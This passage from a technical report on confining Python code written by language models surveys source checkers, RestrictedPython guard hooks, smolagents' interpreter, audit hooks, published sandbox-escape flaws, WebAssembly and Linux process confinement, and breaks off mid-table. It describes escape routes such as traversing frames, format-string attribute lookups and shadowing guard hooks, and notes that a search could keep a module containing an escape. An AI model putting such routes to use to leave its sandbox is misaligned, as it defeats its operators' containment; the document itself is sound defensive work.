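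AST-GUARD, the source check in MoMHa, is mainly a denylist. Mukherjee and Tanjim name 16 banned modules, including `os`, `socket` and `subprocess`, and indicate that the full list is longer. They also ban 13 calls, such as `open`, `exec` and `getattr`, and eight attribute names, such as `popen` and `urlopen`. The source must define a class called `Harness` with two required methods. Each task domain adds its own import allowlist. These allowlists are strict for coding and database queries and permissive for tasks such as text classification and fact checking.

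Banning attributes by name can block harmless code and miss dangerous code. The published list includes `system`, presumably because `os.system` runs shell commands, but a scaffold might also use that name for the system prompt it sends to a model. The list omits the double-underscore attributes that link an object to its class.

*DrugClaw and DrugAudit* uses both a denylist and allowlists. Its safe sublanguage bans nine node types: `while` loops, `with` blocks, three asynchronous constructs, class definitions, `global`, `nonlocal` and `lambda`. It allows imports of only four modules, `json`, `math`, `re` and `statistics`, and its allowlist of built-ins contains basic types, a few exceptions and helpers such as `len` and `sorted`. The running example satisfies these rules, but the `lambda` version fails here too. Because node types are checked against a denylist, a later Python version could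 add a construct that the check lets through.

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* permits 24 modules, including NumPy, a large numerical library. It checks imports in the syntax tree and again with a hook while the code runs, because code can trigger imports indirectly and a static check covers only the import statements in the source. For built-ins, however, it uses a denylist of names.

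| Check | Node types | Imports | Built-in functions | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for the running example | allowlist | `math` only | allowlist of six | two permitted pairs |
| AST-GUARD | no general rule | denylist, plus an allowlist for each domain | 13 banned calls | eight banned names |
| *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* | nine banned | four permitted | allowlist | double-underscore names blocked at run time |
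| *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* | `while` flagged, not rejected | 24 permitted | denylist | double-underscore names and NumPy file functions banned |

Mukherjee and Tanjim also measure how often candidates comply, using six structural checks such as whether the source parses and whether it avoids banned imports. Candidates from their system score 1.00 in all 17 domains because AST-GUARD rejects anything that would score lower. A comparison search without the guard averaged 0.62 over the seven domains in which its proposer wrote code. Its failures suggest that much of what such a check stops is broken rather than dangerous code. In two of those domains every candidate failed to parse, and in two others the failures came from banned attributes and missing `Harness` classes.

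### What permitting eval and compile costs

For mathematics problems, AST-GUARD permits `eval` and `compile` so that a scaffold can parse expressions. Both functions treat text as Python code, and that text may not exist yet when AST-GUARD checks the program. In the tree, `eval(answer)` is only a call with the name `answer` inside it. If `answer` later contains a call to `open`, the ban on `open` won't catch it, because AST-GUARD inspected only the outer program. Permitting these functions therefore limits the other bans to code that the proposer wrote out in full.

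The text might also come from someone else. A mathematics scaffold would probably pass a model's answer to `eval`, so anyone who could influence that answer, such as the person who words the problem, could influence what runs.

With this relaxation, safety depends on the sandbox around the scaffold. Mukherjee and Tanjim describe the sandbox's resource limits and cleared environment, but they don't mention a block on network or file access. They state that the released scaffolds have all passed AST-GUARD and cannot perform filesystem or network operations, but passing AST-GUARD is not enough to show that this is true of the mathematics scaffolds.

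The host program could replace `eval` with a narrower function that parses the answer as a single expression, accepts only numbers and the four basic operations, and calculates the result from the syntax tree. The function would parse `2*(3+4)` into three constants and two operations, and it would reject any call or attribute access. It would also have to exclude or limit powers, since `9**9**9` has about 370 million digits. A steering module needs neither `eval` nor this function, because it receives numbers rather than text to evaluate.

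### Permitted libraries

Allowing a module permits everything it can do. NumPy can read and write files, so the rules in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* also reject its file functions by name, such as `load`, `save` and `memmap`. This is a denylist inside a permitted library, and someone has to revisit it whenever NumPy adds a function. The same rules reject `getattr` but permit the standard module `operator`, which can also fetch an attribute by a name given as text. The paper assumes the code's writer is cooperative, so this gap is consistent with its threat model, but the rules would not suit a hostile writer.

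*SpatialClaw* (2026) describes an agent that writes Python to answer spatial questions. Its checker walks the syntax tree and rejects file access, network access, `exec`, `eval` and direct imports of GPU libraries. A second pass searches the source text for methods that write files, such as `.save` and `.to_csv`. These method names also appear in the tree as attributes, so an attribute allowlist would reject them along with every other unlisted method, regardless of spacing or spelling.

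Allowing one module can also give code access to others that the allowlist leaves out, because a module's attributes often include the modules it has imported. Condition 3 prevents this by permitting individual module-attribute pairs, such as `math.log`, instead of whole modules.

Even `math`, which only works with numbers, contains functions a designer may want to exclude. Its factorial function can run for a very long time if the argument is large enough. Regular expressions, which DrugClaw permits through `re`, can also take exponential time on some inputs.

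### What the tree does not settle

The rule for the running example avoids most dynamic behavior by excluding the constructs that produce it. A checker that permits more of the language has to handle expressions whose meaning depends on values known only at run time. In `getattr(x, name)`, `name` determines which attribute the program reads. Python's string formatting can also look up attributes named inside an ordinary string, without any attribute nodes for them in the tree. The checker can reject such constructs or defer them to a run-time check.

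Syntax also does not show what a piece of code is for. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* includes a condition in which models write game players that may not search ahead or simulate the game. No static rule can enforce this exactly, so the system flags suspicious patterns such as queues and heaps, and it flagged 56 of 138 players. A queue can be legitimate, because the prompt allowed players to compute distances and connected regions in the current frame, and an ordinary program for either task may use one. Among the four strongest models, the flagged players scored no higher than the others (0.38 against 0.44), so the flags do not show that any player gained by breaking the rule.

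A syntax check also does not limit running time or memory. A module could use only permitted nodes to start with the number 10 and square it 40 times in a `for` loop, and the result would have about 1.1 trillion digits. Three nested loops over 10,000 values each would need a trillion steps.

Banning `while` does not solve this. *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* describes its ban as excluding unbounded iteration, but its list still allows `for` loops and function definitions. A function that calls itself twice can take exponential time, so the system also has a hard timeout, which ended fewer than 0.5% of calls. *STELP* (2026), a system for running model-written programs, blocks loops that begin with `while True`. A loop with any other condition that stays true runs just as long, so STELP also limits loop iterations, stack depth and execution time while the program runs.

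### Rejected code that was harmless

A strict allowlist is more of a drawback when the proposer often writes code that falls outside it. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit*, the check rejected fewer than 1% of generated programs. Those programs are short and mostly call one retrieval function, so a small subset of Python is enough for them. After a rejection, the agent calls the retrieval function directly with the original query, which corresponds to the controller's default choice in the running example.

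MoMHa's programs are larger. Of about 100 proposals in each domain, about 30 pass four gates: AST-GUARD, a trial run with a mock model, a budgeted evaluation and a minimum reward. The roughly 70 rejected include weak and malformed candidates as well as forbidden code, and Mukherjee and Tanjim give no separate figure for AST-GUARD.

One experiment isolates the effect by repeating the search in three domains with GPT-5.4 as the proposer. In mathematics and coding, GPT-5.4 wrote scaffolds that called `getattr`, which programmers often use to supply a default when an attribute is missing. AST-GUARD rejected the scaffolds, and the system fell back to a baseline whose combined score for accuracy, safety and token use was about zero. In the third domain, which tests responses to requests for help with illegal activity, GPT-5.4 scored 0.709, against 0.530 for the usual proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.6.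 The near-zero scores were therefore probably due more to the ban on `getattr` than to the model's ability. The ban is especially odd in mathematics, where AST-GUARD permitted `eval`, which can do everything that `getattr` does.

Feedback could have reduced this loss, but MoMHa logs a rejection and continues with the next proposal. *SpatialClaw* returns the error message to the agent, which can revise its code within the same step. *STELP* turns its error report into instructions for the model. In one example, it blocked a call to a forbidden double-underscore method, and Llama 3.3 70B then rewrote the program without the call and kept its logic. For a steering module, the message can be as short as "line 5: lambda is not permitted". This message depends only on the module's source, so it reveals nothing about the evaluator.

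Checkers also make mistakes about names. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, one security check did not recognise names defined in helper functions inside the main function, and it kept issuing warnings about legitimate code from the seventh iteration on. The rule for the running example avoids this by collecting D from the whole module. It may therefore accept a name that Python cannot find at run time, but then the module crashes and the controller uses its default choice.

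Some systems flag code without rejecting it. In *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, 210 of 3,719 submitted networks (5.6%) were flagged. Most of the flags (193) were for `while` loops, 5 were for linear-algebra routines and the rest were for too many numeric literals. Banning `while` outright, as DrugClaw does, would have rejected about 5% of the networks. Excluding all the flagged networks would have changed each reported success rate by at most 0.023. Flags suit rules about fairness or style, where a person can review the cases later, but not rules that protect credentials or test data, because the code has already run by the time anyone reads the flag.

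### Testing the checker on each Python version

According to the documentation for Python's *ast* module, the abstract syntax may change with each release. Python 3.15, for example, adds the explicit lazy imports introduced in *PEP 810* (2025), which delay loading a module until the program first uses it. Large applications often start slowly, partly because of the import system, according to Python's release notes.

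A checker that rejects unknown node types does not detect Python 3.15's lazy imports. *Changes from Python 3.14 to Python 3.15*, an audit by the RestrictedPython project, explains that a lazy import has no node type of its own and only sets a new field, `is_lazy`, on the two existing import nodes. RestrictedPython, a library for running a limited subset of Python, rejects unfamiliar nodes by default, but that default does not apply to lazy imports.

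Condition 1 detects this change because it compares fields as well as types. On Python 3.15 it would reject every import, including `import math` in the running example, until someone had reviewed the new field. This would be inconvenient but hard to overlook. A lazy import of `math` would be harmless here, but in a system that checks imports with a run-time hook, a reviewer would have to work out when the hook runs for lazy imports.

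Condition 1 does not detect every change. Python 3.15, for example, makes the value in a dictionary comprehension optional but keeps the same type and field names. A checker that expects a node there may raise an exception when the value is missing. Any exception inside the checker must therefore count as a rejection.

Before moving to a new Python version, a designer can generate the list of node types and fields from the `ast` module and compare it with the stored one. The designer must also compare the published grammars, since changes such as the optional value do not alter that list. A person then needs to decide how to handle each difference, even if they choose to keep rejecting the construct.

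The checker also needs two collections of test programs. The first contains programs it must accept, including the running example, which must still return B and 5 for the data used above. The second contains programs it must reject, with at least one for each node type outside K and for each way of breaking conditions 2 to 6. It should include oversized and deeply nested source, and names with unusual Unicode characters, some of which Python converts to ordinary letters while parsing. To check the second collection, the designer can switch off one condition at a time and confirm that the checker then accepts at least one program it should reject. For example, if switching off condition 5 changes no result, the collection lacks a program that gives a variable the name of a built-in.

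The checker and the worker should run exactly the same Python version. The parser has an option for selecting an older grammar, but Python's documentation states only that it "will attempt" to use that grammar.

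## Enforcing restrictions inside Python while the code runs

A host program must check each operation as it happens if it permits expressions such as `getattr(x, name)`, because a source check cannot determine whether they are safe. It can remove built-in functions, insert a check before each sensitive operation, or run the code with its own interpreter. With any of these methods, the restricted code still runs in an ordinary Python process and handles the same kinds of objects as the host program. Several of the escapes described below exploit this.

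### Reduced built-ins

When a function uses a name such as `sum`, Python looks for it among the function's own variables, then among the global variables, and finally in a table of built-in functions. The dictionary of global variables holds this table under the key `__builtins__`, so the host can supply a smaller one. For the running example, the driver in the worker could do this:

```python
import math

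def import_math(name, *rest):
    if name != "math":
        raise ImportError(name)
    return math

allowed = {"abs": abs, "len": len, "max": max, "min": min,
           "range": range, "sum": sum, "__import__": import_math}
namespace = {"__builtins__": allowed}
exec(code, namespace)
answer = namespace["choose"](candidates)
```

Here `exec` runs the top level of the steering module. For `import math`, Python calls the function stored in the table under `__import__`, which returns `math` and refuses any other module. The rest of the top level defines `choose`, which the driver then calls. If the module tried to open a file, Python would find no `open` in any of the three places it looks and would raise a `NameError`.

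The key must be present. If the host passes an empty dictionary, Python fills in the complete table of built-ins without a warning.

A reduced table removes names, but the objects behind those names still exist in the process. The driver defines `import_math`, which is in the table above, and every function written in Python has a link to the global variables of the file that defined it. Code that could read any attribute of `import_math` could therefore use those variables to recover the full set of built-ins. To prevent this, the sandbox must also restrict attribute access.

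### Guard hooks in RestrictedPython

RestrictedPython provides that restriction through guard hooks, functions of the host that restricted code must pass through for certain operations. The library parses the source, rejects some constructs outright, rewrites the syntax tree and compiles the result. In the running example, it changes the line that computes the bonus to roughly this:

```python
bonus = 0.5 * _getattr_(math, "sqrt")(
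    _getattr_(math, "log")(total) / _getitem_(c, "trials"))
```

The attribute access `math.log` has become a call to `_getattr_` with two arguments, the object and the attribute's name as text. The host decides what `_getattr_` does. A strict version for the steering module needs only a few lines:

```python
def guarded_getattr(obj, name):
    if obj is math and type(name) is str and name in ("log", "sqrt"):
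        return getattr(obj, name)
    raise AttributeError("attribute not permitted")
```

For candidate A, the hook returns the square-root function, then the logarithm function. The logarithm of 25 is about 3.22, `_getitem_` returns A's 20 trials, and the bonus comes to about 0.20, as before. Choosing between A and B takes four calls to `_getattr_` and ten to `_getitem_`, a trivial amount of computation compared with a single model call.

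Other operations have their own hooks. RestrictedPython's *Policies & builtins* explains that an assignment to `x.foo` first passes `x` to `_write_`, which either returns the object or raises an exception. Printed text goes to a collector that the host supplies. Loops and comprehensions need the `_getiter_` hook, according to RestrictedPython's *Basic usage*.

RestrictedPython rewrites the code but leaves the policy to the host. It includes a ready-made `_getattr_` function, which the host has to install, that blocks names starting with an underscore and the `format` method of strings. In one documentation example about printing, the host sets `_getattr_` to Python's ordinary `getattr` instead, so the hook allows any attribute access that reaches it. According to its PyPI page, RestrictedPython "is not a sandbox system or a secured environment".

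Some projects build stricter policies on these hooks. *safepython*, part of Answer.AI's safepyrun, checks methods and other callable attributes against an allowlist for each type. For example, a host can permit the string method `zfill`. *safepython* does not check attributes that are not callable, so protecting private data would require another rule.

For a module that has already passed the strict source check, the attribute hook is a backup that would refuse any unlisted attribute a bug in the checker let through. The hook becomes essential if the designer permits `getattr` or passes objects with methods to the module.

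### An interpreter that walks the syntax tree

Hugging Face's smolagents library runs generated code in its LocalPythonExecutor instead of Python's own interpreter. The executor loads the code's syntax tree and, according to Hugging Face, "executes it operation by operation". For each type of node, it has a function that carries out the corresponding operation.

To evaluate `math.log(total)`, such an interpreter goes through these steps:

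1. It reaches a call node and passes it to the function that handles calls.
2. It finds `math` in its own table of variables, checks that the code may read `log`, and reads that attribute.
3. It looks up `total`, which is 25.
4. It calls the logarithm function and gets about 3.22.
5. It checks the result before handing it to the division.

The check on results is meant to catch forbidden objects returned by permitted operations. Hugging Face introduced it as a safety layer that allows numbers, strings, lists and other basic types, and blocks dangerous functions and modules such as `os.system` and `subprocess`.

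This design gives the host control over every step, and code that uses an unsupported construct fails because no function exists to carry it out. But the developers have to reproduce much of Python's behavior and attach the right check to each part. The values are still ordinary Python objects. The `math.log` in step 4 is the same function the host program would use, and once the interpreter has called a library function, it does not supervise what happens inside.

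The default configuration permits only a short list of imports, which a developer can extend through the `additional_authorized_imports` setting. *Autonomous AI Agents*, by the security firm NCC Group, advises against extending this list. It recommends limiting generated Python to logic, mathematics, string handling and calls to tools or other agents, and having developers write specific, constrained tools for services and databases. A steering module needs only arithmetic, so it fits within that advice.

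### How ordinary objects lead back to the host

All three methods face the same problem. Their restrictions hold only if the restricted code cannot start from the objects the host gives it and, through permitted operations, reach a forbidden object, such as the function that opens files.

Permitting another operation or handing over another object can enlarge R(S) but never shrink it. The host must block every path to H because an attacker needs only one.

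Python has many paths between objects because its objects give access to information about themselves. Values link to their classes, classes link to related classes, and functions link to global variables. While a function runs, Python keeps a record called a frame, which holds the function's local variables and a link to its caller's frame. An exception carries a traceback, which links to frames. Debuggers and error reports depend on these links, so Python cannot simply drop them.

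In the running example, the driver calls `choose`, so the frame above `choose` belongs to the driver. A module that reached that frame could read the driver's variables. This exposes little of value if the module runs in a worker that holds only the search state and a pipe, but it may expose the credentials and the score records if the module runs inside the controller.

The host cannot delete every dangerous function, because Python itself needs some of them. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018) gives the example of turning text into bytecode. Without this ability, Python could not import modules from source files. If it remains for Python's own use, restricted code has too many indirect ways to reach it.

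### Python's restricted mode and pysandbox

Python once included a restricted mode. The module `rexec` ran code with limited permissions, and `Bastion` controlled access to objects. Python's *Restricted Execution* explains that the interpreter restricted any code whose table of built-ins was not the standard one. Restricted code could not follow the link from a function to its global variables. Grail, a web browser written in Python, used the mode to run small programs from web pages.

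The default policy was loose by today's standards. According to Python's *rexec*, it withheld only three built-ins, because the great majority were considered harmless, and its replacement for `open` let code read any file but not write one. It did not limit memory or processor time. A steering module under these defaults could have read the evaluator's test cases from disk. Python's developers disabled both modules in version 2.3 because of "known and not readily fixable security holes" and removed `rexec` in Python 3.

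Victor Stinner, a developer of CPython (the standard implementation of Python, written in C), tried again in 2010 with pysandbox, which hid sensitive attributes and placed barriers between trusted and untrusted code. In *The pysandbox project is broken*, Stinner (2013) recounts that three months after the release, someone found a way to modify the table of built-ins. He blocked common operations that remove dictionary entries, but another dictionary method allowed the same thing. He later removed the time limit because it could not interrupt long calculations in C code.

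In 2013, participants in a security challenge found two more flaws in less than a day. One let them read files through the error message for invalid source code, because the message quotes the offending line. The other let them reach the trusted program's global variables by following a traceback through the frames.

Stinner fixed both and then abandoned the design. He argues that a security boundary should be small enough to audit, but pysandbox depended on two directories of CPython with more than 126,000 lines of C code, where a single bug could be enough for an attacker. The protections also made Python hard to use. Untrusted code could not delete a dictionary entry, and Stinner judged pysandbox impractical for anything more complex than `1+(2*3)`. He recommends putting the whole Python process in a sandbox outside Python. Coghlan (2013), replying to him, trusts only operating-system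 mechanisms, and even those only "remotely". He adds that Lua is also hard to secure within one process, although its implementation is much smaller.

Stinner's objection about usability matters less for steering modules. The module in the running example receives plain data and needs little more than the arithmetic he thought pysandbox could handle. His objection about the size of CPython still applies in part, because any permitted operation may run buggy C code.

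### Audit hooks

Since version 3.8, Python programs have been able to register an audit hook, a function that Python calls with the name and arguments of certain events, such as opening a file, importing a module or connecting to another machine. The hook can log the event, raise an exception to stop the operation, or end the process. Python provides no official way to remove a hook once it is registered.

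Dower, who proposed the feature, states that "This is not sandboxing". In the proposal, he explains why, starting with the failure of every past attempt to sandbox CPython. He considers detection more valuable than early prevention, because attackers who are blocked at once tend to switch to methods that are harder to detect. But he concedes that hooks can stop an operation safely and so allow some degree of sandboxing.

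In 2021, the organisers of a hacking contest built a challenge around a sandbox made of audit hooks, and Python's security team received several reports of flaws as a result. Stinner responded that the audit hook proposal explicitly excludes sandboxing. According to Python's documentation, malicious code can "trivially disable or bypass" hooks registered from Python. The host must register any hooks that matter for security through Python's C interface before the interpreter starts, and it should also remove or closely monitor modules that can modify memory directly.

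In the running example, an audit hook is a simple way to detect problems. After the module loads, `choose` only does arithmetic and reads from lists and dictionaries, so it should not open files, import modules or contact other machines. If the driver's hook records any of these events during a decision, something is wrong with the module or the checker. A hostile module that had already escaped could suppress the record, so an empty log is weak evidence of good behavior.

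### Recent flaws in RestrictedPython

GCVE's *Restrictedpython*, an entry in a public database of software flaws, lists six flaws in the RestrictedPython library between 2023 and September 2026. The count partly reflects how closely people have examined the code, and some of the flaws affect only hosts with a particular configuration. Still, two of the flaws were new in 2026, although the library's developers have worked on restricting Python code for over twenty years.

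CVE-2024-47532 let restricted code obtain protected information by using an `AttributeError` together with the standard module `string`. Python raises this error when it fails to find an attribute, and since Python 3.10 the error has carried a reference to the object on which the lookup failed. The reference has a public name, so a rule against leading underscores does not stop code from reading it. A new version of Python had thus enlarged R(S), as defined earlier, although the host had changed nothing. Version 7.3 fixes the vulnerability, and OSV's *CVE-2024-47532* (2024) mentions removing `string` from the restricted environment as a workaround for applications that don't need it.

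CVE-2025-22153 was caused by a type confusion bug in CPython's `try/except*`, which was introduced in Python 3.11 to handle several exceptions at once. The bug was present in CPython versions from 3.11 until 3.13.2. In type confusion, the interpreter treats an object as a different type and so misreads its memory. Guard hooks check operations on intact objects, so they offer no protection once this has happened. NVD's *CVE-2025-22153 Detail* (2025) lists RestrictedPython 6.0 up to but not including 8.0 as affected, with no known workaround. RestrictedPython's developers fixed the flaw by dropping support for `try/except*`, which they thought was probably useless in restricted code.

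Rewritten code finds the guard hooks by name, and in Python a function's parameter takes precedence over a global with the same name. A function with a parameter called `_getattr_` would therefore replace the host's policy with its own. RestrictedPython rejected such names for ordinary, variable-length and keyword-only parameters, but it did not reject them for positional-only parameters, which a caller can supply only by position. Python has had these since version 3.8 in 2019. RestrictedPython 8.3 fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-55830, in June 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55830* (2026) notes that the consequences depend on the host. If the host also pickles objects that the restricted code controls, an attacker may be able to run arbitrary code.

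A source checker can avoid this kind of gap by collecting names from every parameter node in the syntax tree, because Python uses the same node type for all kinds of parameters.

Another flaw, CVE-2026-76825, involves text formatting and became public in September 2026. Python's `string.Formatter` class looks up attributes internally, bypassing the guard hooks. If a host exposed the class or the `string` module, restricted code could reach files and run arbitrary code. Version 8.4 fixes this. An earlier flaw, CVE-2023-41039, also came from formatting. asteval, another Python library that evaluates code by walking a syntax tree, had a similar flaw that let a malicious format string get past all its restrictions, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1195* (2026).

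The source rule for the running example would have rejected code that exploited any of the RestrictedPython flaws described here. It forbids `try` statements, string methods, imports other than `math`, and parameter names that start with an underscore. This is partly luck, because the rule's author only had to leave out features that the module doesn't use, and did not need to foresee the flaws.

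### Recent flaws in smolagents

The published flaws in LocalPythonExecutor affect both its allowlists and its attribute checks. CVE-2025-5120 let attackers use permitted modules and functions to run arbitrary code on the host. OSV's *CVE-2025-5120* (2025) lists only version 1.14.0 as affected but lists 1.17.0 as the fixed version, so it is prudent to treat all versions before 1.17.0 as vulnerable. Allowing single attributes, as in the running example, leaves much less room for this kind of abuse than allowing whole modules.

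CVE-2025-9959 came from incomplete checks on attributes whose names start and end with two underscores, which include many of Python's links between objects. OSV's *CVE-2025-9959* (2025) lists every version before 1.21.0 as affected and adds that the attacker needs a prompt injection to make the agent write the malicious code. Such an injection may not be hard if the agent reads web pages or users' files.

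Another flaw, CVE-2026-4963, appeared in 2026. PT Security's *Hugging Face · Smolagents · CVE-2026-4963* traces it to the functions that evaluate calls, `with` blocks and assignments such as `x += 1` in the development version 1.25.0.dev0. PT Security lists no fixed version and suggests restricting these functions as a temporary measure, but without call evaluation the interpreter could not run even `math.log(total)`.

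Most of these records include a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Scores for the same flaw can differ widely, so the table shows who assigned each one.

| Flaw | Class | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-47532 | protected object reachable through an error | RestrictedPython before 7.3 | 7.3 | OSV: 8.7 (CVSS 4.0) |
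| CVE-2025-22153 | type confusion in CPython | RestrictedPython 6.0 to before 8.0 | 8.0 | GCVE: 7.9 |
| CVE-2026-55830 | parameter names missing from a check | RestrictedPython before 8.3 | 8.3 | GitLab: 8.3 |
| CVE-2026-76825 | formatting that bypasses guard hooks | RestrictedPython before 8.4 | 8.4 | GCVE: 8.4 |
| CVE-2025-5120 | abuse of permitted modules and functions | smolagents 1.14.0, probably all before 1.17.0 | 1.17.0 | OSV: 7.6, from the bug-bounty platform huntr |
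| CVE-2025-9959 | incomplete checks on double-underscore attributes | smolagents before 1.21.0 | 1.21.0 | OSV: 7.6, from the security firm JFrog |
| CVE-2026-4963 | code injection in the interpreter's functions | smolagents 1.25.0.dev0 | none listed | no score in PT Security's description |

A second record for CVE-2025-5120, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-542* (2026), lists a score of 9.9 instead of 7.6. Both scores use the same ratings for damage to confidentiality, integrity and availability. Unlike the 7.6 score, the 9.9 score is based on the assumptions that no user has to take part in the attack and that the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The second assumption seems right for a sandbox escape, since the sandbox was meant to protect the program around it.

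*CVE-2024-47532* (2024), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, lists the flaw's severity as 8.7 under version 4.0 of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System and 6.5 under version 3. A designer who compares flaws by score should at least use scores from the same version.

### How far trust in the author helps

These tools fit well in Zope, the web application server from which RestrictedPython grew. Its site administrators write short scripts in the restricted language, and the restrictions mainly prevent mistakes, since an administrator who wanted to damage the site would have easier ways to do it. When a flaw in RestrictedPython and a related package let such scripts reach objects outside the sandbox, Zope's maintainers judged the risk to be limited because normally only administrators can add or edit scripts.

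The table's severity score of 8.3 for CVE-2026-55830 is based on the same assumption, that the attacker already has high privileges on the system. If the attacker needs no privileges and the other metrics stay the same, the CVSS formula gives 9.6. The higher score fits a steering module better whenever outside text can reach the proposer's prompt, because whoever wrote the text needs no account on the machine.

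A proposer is also less predictable than an administrator, even when nobody attacks it. The search could keep a module that contained an escape, even an accidental one, if the escape raised the score. Reviewing every module by hand before it runs could restore some of the trust that Zope relies on, but most designers use a proposer to avoid that work.

Hugging Face, which develops smolagents, calls the library's local executor "a first layer of security" and warns that no solution is completely safe. For true isolation, it recommends running the code in a separate sandbox, such as a container. This advice, Stinner's experience and the list of flaws are good reasons never to make restrictions inside Python the only boundary for code written by a language model.

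Runtime restrictions inside Python are still worth having in a confined process. A guard hook can refuse access to a single attribute and name it in the error message, so the proposer can correct the module. The operating system handles only the resulting system calls, so it can't give that detail. The hook also means an attacker has to find two flaws instead of one. These benefits are modest for a module as simple as the running example, because the source check already covers nearly everything. A designer could reasonably use only the source check and reduced built-ins, and spend the remaining effort on confining the process.

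### Separate interpreters and WebAssembly

Another approach is to run the module in an interpreter whose values are not objects of the host's Python, so links between objects lead only to other objects of that interpreter. LocalPythonExecutor and asteval do not qualify because they work with the host's own objects. The additional interpreters that Python 3.14 can create within one process do not qualify either. Each has its own modules, but they all share the process's memory and permissions.

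One candidate is Starlark, a small language with Python-like syntax that Google developed for configuring software builds. It cannot access files or the network unless the host adds functions that do so, and it forbids `while` loops and recursion. The running example would need three changes, because Starlark has no `import` statement, generator expressions or `sum`. The host would supply `math`, and the module would add up the trials in a loop. The proposer would also have to learn which parts of Python are missing, and language models' training data probably contains far less Starlark than Python.

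PyPy, an alternative implementation of Python, once offered almost the whole language in a sandbox. Its interpreter sent every system call to a separate trusted process, which decided how to answer. Stinner compares this to a portable version of Linux's system call filtering. In reply, Fijalkowski (2013), a PyPy developer, offered it as a system that provided both full Python and security. PyPy's developers later stopped maintaining the sandboxed version, so it is a poor choice for new work.

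WebAssembly lets the host keep CPython and isolate the whole interpreter. A WebAssembly program cannot address memory outside its own block, and it can affect the rest of the machine only by calling functions the host supplies. If the host runs CPython compiled to WebAssembly, the steering module can follow any link between Python objects and still reach only objects inside that block. Even a type confusion bug like the one behind CVE-2025-22153 would corrupt only the inner interpreter's memory.

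Running Python in WebAssembly has become practical for small programs. Since Python 3.13, CPython's developers have supported builds for WASI, a standard set of system functions for WebAssembly, at the second of their three support levels. Pyodide, a separate project, packages CPython and many scientific libraries for browsers and other JavaScript environments.

The main drawbacks are reduced compatibility and speed. Python code in WebAssembly usually cannot start other processes or use threads, and libraries with parts written in C need a special build. The interpreter also takes longer to start and runs more slowly than an ordinary one. These limits don't matter much for the running example. It would run unchanged because `math` comes with the interpreter, and its calculations take far less time than a model call. A module that depended on a large numerical library would be harder to move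 to WebAssembly.

The designer must still trust the runtime that executes the WebAssembly program and the functions that the host supplies. CPython needs to read its standard library, so a WASI host has to open a directory for it, which should be read-only and contain nothing else. In Pyodide, Python code can by default reach objects in the surrounding JavaScript environment. If that environment is a server-side program with access to files, the module may get more access than the designer intended.

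A steering module needs very few host functions. One could deliver the search state, another accept the reply, and a third forward model calls if the policy allows them. None should accept a file path or a network address, for the same reason that the controller's messages have no fields for them. Even a single host function, as in *Beyond Static Endpoints*, is only as safe as the endpoints the host exposes through it.

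The runtime can have flaws too. Coghlan pointed to the many vulnerabilities in the Java virtual machine, which was also meant to contain untrusted programs, as a sign of how hard sandboxing is. WebAssembly's design is much simpler than Java's, but its runtimes compile untrusted code into machine instructions, and a mistake in that step could expose the host's memory. The runtime should therefore run in the worker, not the controller, so that a flaw exposes only a process with no credentials or test data.

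## Confining the process and cutting off the network

By default, a new worker has all the rights of the user who started it. It can read that user's files, connect to other machines and start programs. A steering module that gets past the source check and the restrictions inside Python gains the same rights, so the controller has to remove those rights from the worker before it loads the module. Linux has several mechanisms for this, all enforced by the kernel.

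### From launch to the first instruction

The worker for the running example needs an interpreter, some memory and the pipes to the controller. A launcher can remove almost everything else in this order:

1. Start a new interpreter. Unlike a forked copy, it contains none of the controller's memory.
2. Pass a clean environment. This removes inherited keys, as well as settings that could make Python load extra code at start-up.
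3. Close every file descriptor except those for the pipes and the error log. A file descriptor is the number through which a process uses an open file, pipe or connection.
4. Switch to an unprivileged user account that owns nothing. The worker can then no longer open the controller's private files or send it signals.
5. Create new namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own version of a resource such as the process list, the directory tree or the network, so the worker can no longer see other processes or use the machine's network interfaces.
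6. Mount only the interpreter and its standard library, both read-only. No other file on the machine then has a path that the worker could open.
7. Apply Landlock rules, which limit what the process may do with the files it can still see.
8. Install a seccomp filter, which removes most system calls.
9. Receive the module, check its source and run it.

The setup handles open file descriptors early because the later steps barely affect them. Linux checks most permissions when a process opens a file, not at each read. According to the kernel's guide, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), Landlock's file restrictions do not apply to anything a process opened before they took effect. Open network connections pose a similar problem, since a filter that blocks new sockets still lets the process write to an existing one.

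The unprivileged user in step 4 can still do steps 5 and 6 because Linux usually lets any user create a user namespace. Inside that namespace, the process holds every capability, which is Linux's term for the separate powers that make up an administrator's rights. The launcher uses these capabilities to create the other namespaces and arrange the mounts, then drops the capabilities. On systems that forbid unprivileged users from creating user namespaces, an administrator's process has to do steps 5 and 6 before it changes to the unprivileged account.

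The launcher has to set up the mounts before it applies Landlock, because a process with Landlock file restrictions can no longer change them. Mounts and Landlock overlap, but each covers gaps in the other. Salaün lists several operations that Landlock cannot yet restrict, including `stat`, which returns a file's size and dates, and `chmod`, which changes its permissions. With Landlock alone, a module could guess a path and check whether a file exists there. If the launcher never mounted the file, the check won't find it.

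Threads also affect the order. Before version 8, Landlock's rules covered only the thread that applied them and any threads or processes that thread started later. Some numerical libraries start threads when imported, so a driver that loads one before applying the rules could leave some threads unrestricted. Newer versions have an option that covers all threads at once.

The seccomp filter comes last because it would block calls that the earlier steps need. It can also be stricter the later it starts. An interpreter opens many files while starting, but once the driver has loaded `ast`, `json` and `math`, the module in the running example needs little more than reading from one pipe, writing to another, managing memory and exiting. The last steps in the driver could look like this:

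```python
def start_worker():
    require(open_descriptors() == EXPECTED_DESCRIPTORS)
    require(landlock_version() >= 10)
    apply_landlock(allowed_paths=[])
    apply_seccomp(allowed_calls=WORKER_CALLS)
    send({"ready": True})
    run_module(receive())
```

Each of these functions stops the worker if it fails. The controller sends the module only after receiving the "ready" message, so even the parser runs under the restrictions. Some parts of Python's standard library load only on first use, and a trial run will show what else the driver must load in advance. Wang and colleagues, whose candidate scaffolds are larger programs, leave their worker some read access.

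### What Landlock and seccomp cover

Landlock has gained abilities with almost every version. The kernel reports its version number to any program that asks.

| Landlock version | What a program can newly restrict |
|---|---|
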